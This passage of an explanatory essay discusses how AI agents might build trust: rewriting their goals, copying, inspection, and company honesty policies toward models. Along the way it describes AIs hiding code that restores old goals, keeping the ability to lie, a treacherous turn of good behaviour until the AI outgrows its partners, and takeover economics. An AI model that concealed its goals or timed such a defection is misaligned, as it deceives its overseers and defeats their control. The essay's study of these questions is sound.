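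Miller and colleagues see this temptation too. An AI could change its goals and hide a program near its code that later restores the old ones. Its partners would search for the program, and so would the AI, because reverting would work against its new goals. But searching takes resources, and partners who still fear a relapse will offer less for the change.

Changing one's goals also carries a risk that a contract doesn't. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes thumbtacks agree to value both products equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the original paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself with a rule against any further change that would be bad by its original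 goal. But the thumbtack maker would then worry that the next change, judged only by its effect on paperclips, would drop the thumbtacks.

Agents have less drastic options than rewriting their own goals. They could put down deposits, or build a new AI whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, as Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. Rewriting seems worth the risk mainly when partners can't list in advance all the ways they might be cheated.

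An agent would also sometimes want to keep the ability to lie. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If the AI is a known liar, attackers ignore what it says and raid the fields, so it loses 20. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses nothing half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. An honest AI could avoid this if it could also bind itself never to discuss its defences, because its silence would then reveal nothing.

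The pressure on an AI to change its goals is strongest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs have the same technology, can't agree to limit their rivalry, and die if they fall slightly behind. Suppose half of Bill's concern is for his friends and 51 percent of Cindy's is for hers. Other things being equal, you would rather have Cindy as an ally, so Bill has to raise his share to 52 percent. Eventually, every survivor gives up nearly everything it originally wanted in order to influence others. This is a thought experiment with extreme assumptions. The goals that survive are whichever ones get the best treatment from others, so they needn't be honest or kind, and may include a visible taste for revenge.

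### Copies of a trusted agent

An agent that has earned trust can also be copied. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, all its copies will share the same goals, and their behaviour will provide a lot of data for predicting what any one of them will do. A $1 million inspection is expensive for a single agent but costs only $1 per copy when spread over a million copies. The copies would need the same instructions as well as the same weights, as the Bird Labs model showed.

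Copies can also have more to lose. In the earlier reputation example, a firm could gain 30 by cheating and stood to lose future premiums worth 45, so honesty paid only if customers were more than two thirds likely to find out. Suppose 1,000 copies each earn those premiums, and customers drop all of them when one cheats. The premiums at risk are then worth 45,000, so honesty pays if the chance of detection is above 1 in 1,500, as long as the copy tempted to cheat cares what happens to the other 999. If all 1,000 cheated on the same day, the threshold would return to two thirds, but 1,000 frauds are much harder to hide than one.

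Uniformity makes agents vulnerable, because an attacker can experiment on one copy until it finds a weakness and then use that weakness against all of them.

A large enough family of copies may hardly need outsiders. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that if software could imitate human brains closely enough to do their work, evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge illustrates the advantage with an ancient Egyptian pharaoh who wanted more land and had to send a general, who might then try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge thinks such problems are what limits the size of empires, so AI organisations could grow much larger. A group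 of copies that does its own research, manufacturing and shipping can trust its members completely and ignore outsiders who refuse to deal with it.

### When rivals can't wait or can't check

Clifton doubts that very capable AIs will always manage to prove their intentions to each other, and gives three reasons.

The first is haste. Suppose two AIs can't read each other, but each could design a more transparent successor in a year. If spending that year on transparency would leave one decisively behind a rival that spent it on weapons, neither may dare to start. Selection would then favour opaque agents, at least until the race is over.

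AIs may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings, in which case they may be little better than people at avoiding one. The last reason, which might never go away, is that a complex civilisation of AIs may act in a crisis on the basis of too many factors for anyone to summarise. An inspector could then find out what it would do only by running compute-heavy simulations of one crisis after another, and even then might not be able to tell whether the other side had supplied the real data.

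Where inspection fails, lying may be easier than it is today. Bostrom and Shulman warn that AIs that aren't transparent "could be better at lying than humans are". David Friedman's case for honesty relied on most people being poor liars, but an AI doesn't give itself away by blushing. Skilled lying makes inspection more valuable to partners, which increases the pressure on any agent that can let them inspect it. But an honest agent that can't be inspected also lacks the informal signs by which an honest person gains trust, so it loses its advantage over a dishonest rival.

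Millidge considers the opposite extreme, in which AIs read one another's thoughts so well that deception becomes impossible. He observes that many human values exist to prevent cheating and might disappear in such a world. If partners can stop every fraud before it happens, an opportunist is as safe to deal with as an honest agent, so partners have no reason to pay more for honesty. If so, honest dispositions have an advantage only where inspection can show which agents are honest but cannot prevent every fraud.

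### Power instead of trust

Miller and colleagues exempt one kind of agent from their argument: an AI so much stronger than everyone else that it doesn't need to care how they treat it. It can keep its goals and either hide or announce them, because nobody can punish it by refusing to deal with it.

Technology could also make taking more attractive than trading. Bostrom and Shulman note that killing a country's people destroys its production, whereas an attacker who replaces digital minds can leave the hardware intact and keep the output. Suppose a rival's economy is worth 100, trading with it brings 20, and a takeover costs 30. If the takeover destroys 80 percent of the economy, the winner loses 10, so trade is better. If it destroys only 10 percent, the winner gains 60.

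Most agents will be well short of that position. Millidge distinguishes between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. An AI with 40 percent of the world's resources may be stronger than any single rival and still lose to all of them together. But its rivals must keep cooperating, and each would be tempted to trade with it privately. A boycott is more likely to last if they can verify one another's commitments.

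A harder problem is that an AI might welcome every inspection and behave perfectly for the years it needs partners, and then outgrow them. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a race to grow until one side dominates is more likely than an early attack with heavy losses, and that the winner may then be able to coerce the others with few losses. Good behaviour during the race is therefore weak evidence of what the winner will do. A real change of goals would last after the AI had won, so partners might insist on one while they are still strong enough to.

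### Honest agents with bad aims

Even if honest agents win, other people may not benefit. An agent can openly plan to ruin its neighbours without deceiving anyone.

Price-fixing shows the problem on a small scale. When models on Vending-Bench broke their price-fixing agreements, customers probably benefited. Agents that could prove they would keep their word would have made those cartels last. Bostrom and Shulman add that terrorists and other criminals could also use better tools for cooperation. They also expect that despots could become harder to overthrow and have less need to accommodate others. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, which verifiably loyal machines would not do.

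The same tools could help governments regulate cartels, or help a factory and its neighbours agree on a contract that limits its pollution. The outcome depends on who cooperates first, and against whom.

Verifiable honesty also makes threats more effective. Suppose a blackmailer demands 40 and threatens to do 100 worth of damage. Paying makes sense only if it reduces the chance of the damage by at least 40 percentage points. A victim who thinks an untrustworthy blackmailer is 50 percent likely to strike if he refuses, and 30 percent likely to strike even if he pays, should refuse. If the blackmailer can prove that she keeps her word, she is certain to strike if he refuses and certain not to if he pays, so he pays.

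An AI could defend itself by publicly changing its goals so that it would never give in to blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that it would first have to define blackmail, and that a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand. Firm commitments can also conflict. An agent committed to accepting no less than $80 of a shared $100 will do well against most people, but two such agents get nothing. For this reason, Clifton warns that more credibility isn't always better, and that a partial improvement could encourage threats and increase the total damage from conflict.

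Verifiable honesty can prevent bad outcomes caused by distrust, but it doesn't make competition favour good aims over bad ones. Suppose two fishing fleets are emptying a lake that both would like to fish for decades. If each wants a quota but doubts that the other will respect it, verifiable honesty solves their problem. But if one fleet cares only about growing as fast as possible, it will honestly refuse the quota. Suppose that fleet grows 10 percent a year, while an equally honest rival that gives part of its profit to the poor grows 9 percent. If they start out equal, the first fleet will be two and a half times as large as the second after a century. Inspection won't correct this, because both fleets are already honest.

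Clifton mentions that if developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can do well by harming the others, even if this lowers its own score somewhat. Spite could therefore spread among agents that never lie.

Millidge is more hopeful. He argues that human kindness and friendship evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and that AIs might develop similar values for the same reason. He says this would require, among other things, roughly equal power, a memory of past dealings and gains from trade. A commenter on the talk replied that AIs might well develop trust and affection for one another without extending them to people. Human kindness has done little for most of the animals people eat, which suggests that the commenter has a point.

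### People, who have no code to show

People can't prove their honesty by handing over source code, so they will seem like risky partners if AIs come to expect that kind of proof from one another. They may still get deals, but on worse terms. Suppose an AI gains 3 from a deal with a verified partner and nothing from a deal that the other side breaks. Someone who keeps 80 percent of their promises would have to offer the AI a gain of 3.75, or 25 percent more, to match the verified partner. People with land, money or legal authority could afford that, but people with only their labour to sell might not be able to, particularly if AIs do the same work for less.

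People may also become easier to read without agreeing to it. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that can build an accurate model of someone's thoughts and personality from their public behaviour. Honest people might gain from this, as Friedman's honest workers would, but most people couldn't check the AI in return. They could rely on chains of trust, in which each person believes some expert or institution that can verify an AI. If people who trust different authorities find that their AIs agree on a disputed fact, they might all accept it.

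Millidge's remedy is to connect human brains directly to computers, so that people can share their thoughts as AIs do. Peppet's worry about voluntary disclosure would then apply to people's thoughts too.

### Making a company credible to an AI

Institutions are easier to make transparent than brains, and some researchers want AI companies to start with themselves. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes a future company that suspects its model has developed goals of its own. The company could offer the model something it wants in return for evidence about those goals. But the model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control what it sees and remembers, and they routinely test models on invented situations.

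Suppose a model loses 4 units of value by revealing its goals and gains 10 if it receives the promised payment. It should accept only if its estimated probability that the offer is real is above 40 percent. If the company has made nine fake offers for every real one, the model should refuse even the real offers. To make accepting worthwhile, the company would have to cut the fakes to fewer than three for every two real offers.

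Redwood Research makes three proposals:

- The company never deceives its models about the kinds of deal it may one day want to make in earnest.
- It chooses a particular string of text and never lies to a model in a conversation that contains it. Filters stop customers from typing the string.
- It compensates models that suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. To make this possible, it saves their weights and, ideally, their conversations.

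Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check a secret cryptographic key without outside tools, which the AI company could tamper with, so a key may not be safer than a string. Redwood is more hopeful about public commitments, because future models will learn from the internet, and years of real arguments about a company's promise would be difficult to fake.

The proposals restrict some research. Redwood Research thinks an experiment in a paper on "sleeper agents" would break the rule about deals, because a model confessed and the researchers didn't follow through. It approves of a later test in which researchers offered Claude a deal and kept their main promises, but wishes they had warned Claude that other details of the situation might be false.

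Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, rejects the whole approach in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He argues that AIs have no feelings, innate preferences or rights, and that training them to expect rights would make them much harder to control. His objection applies more to compensation than to honesty. An offer can be useful if a model acts as though it had goals, whether or not it feels anything. But a company that trains its models to expect payment may create the demands that worry Suleyman.

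Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, into rules that a company could adopt. The company would use a pair of tags to mark statements that it guarantees are free of deliberate deception. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The company would train its models to tell the real tags from near copies, and would not remove evidence of its own violations from their training data. The policy allows false statements to appear with the tags in two cases, in text from the internet and in tests of models that the company has trained not to rely on the tags.

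The draft acknowledges a dilemma. The company may come to regret a strong commitment in a situation nobody foresaw, and breaking it would damage the trust the policy was meant to build. If the commitments are weak, models may conclude that the company will do only the minimum, and employees may treat everything the policy doesn't forbid as permitted.

Forethought proposes that the company commit more firmly to some rules than to others and specify how it can change the rest. But the draft doesn't yet identify the firmer rules, and on compensation it offers only a statement of intent. A model would need this information before deciding whether to believe an offer. The company could reasonably make the rule about tagged statements permanent, since it can always leave the tags out. It has less reason to promise unlimited compensation, and Redwood Research accepts that compensation would have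 to be capped. No company could fully compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.
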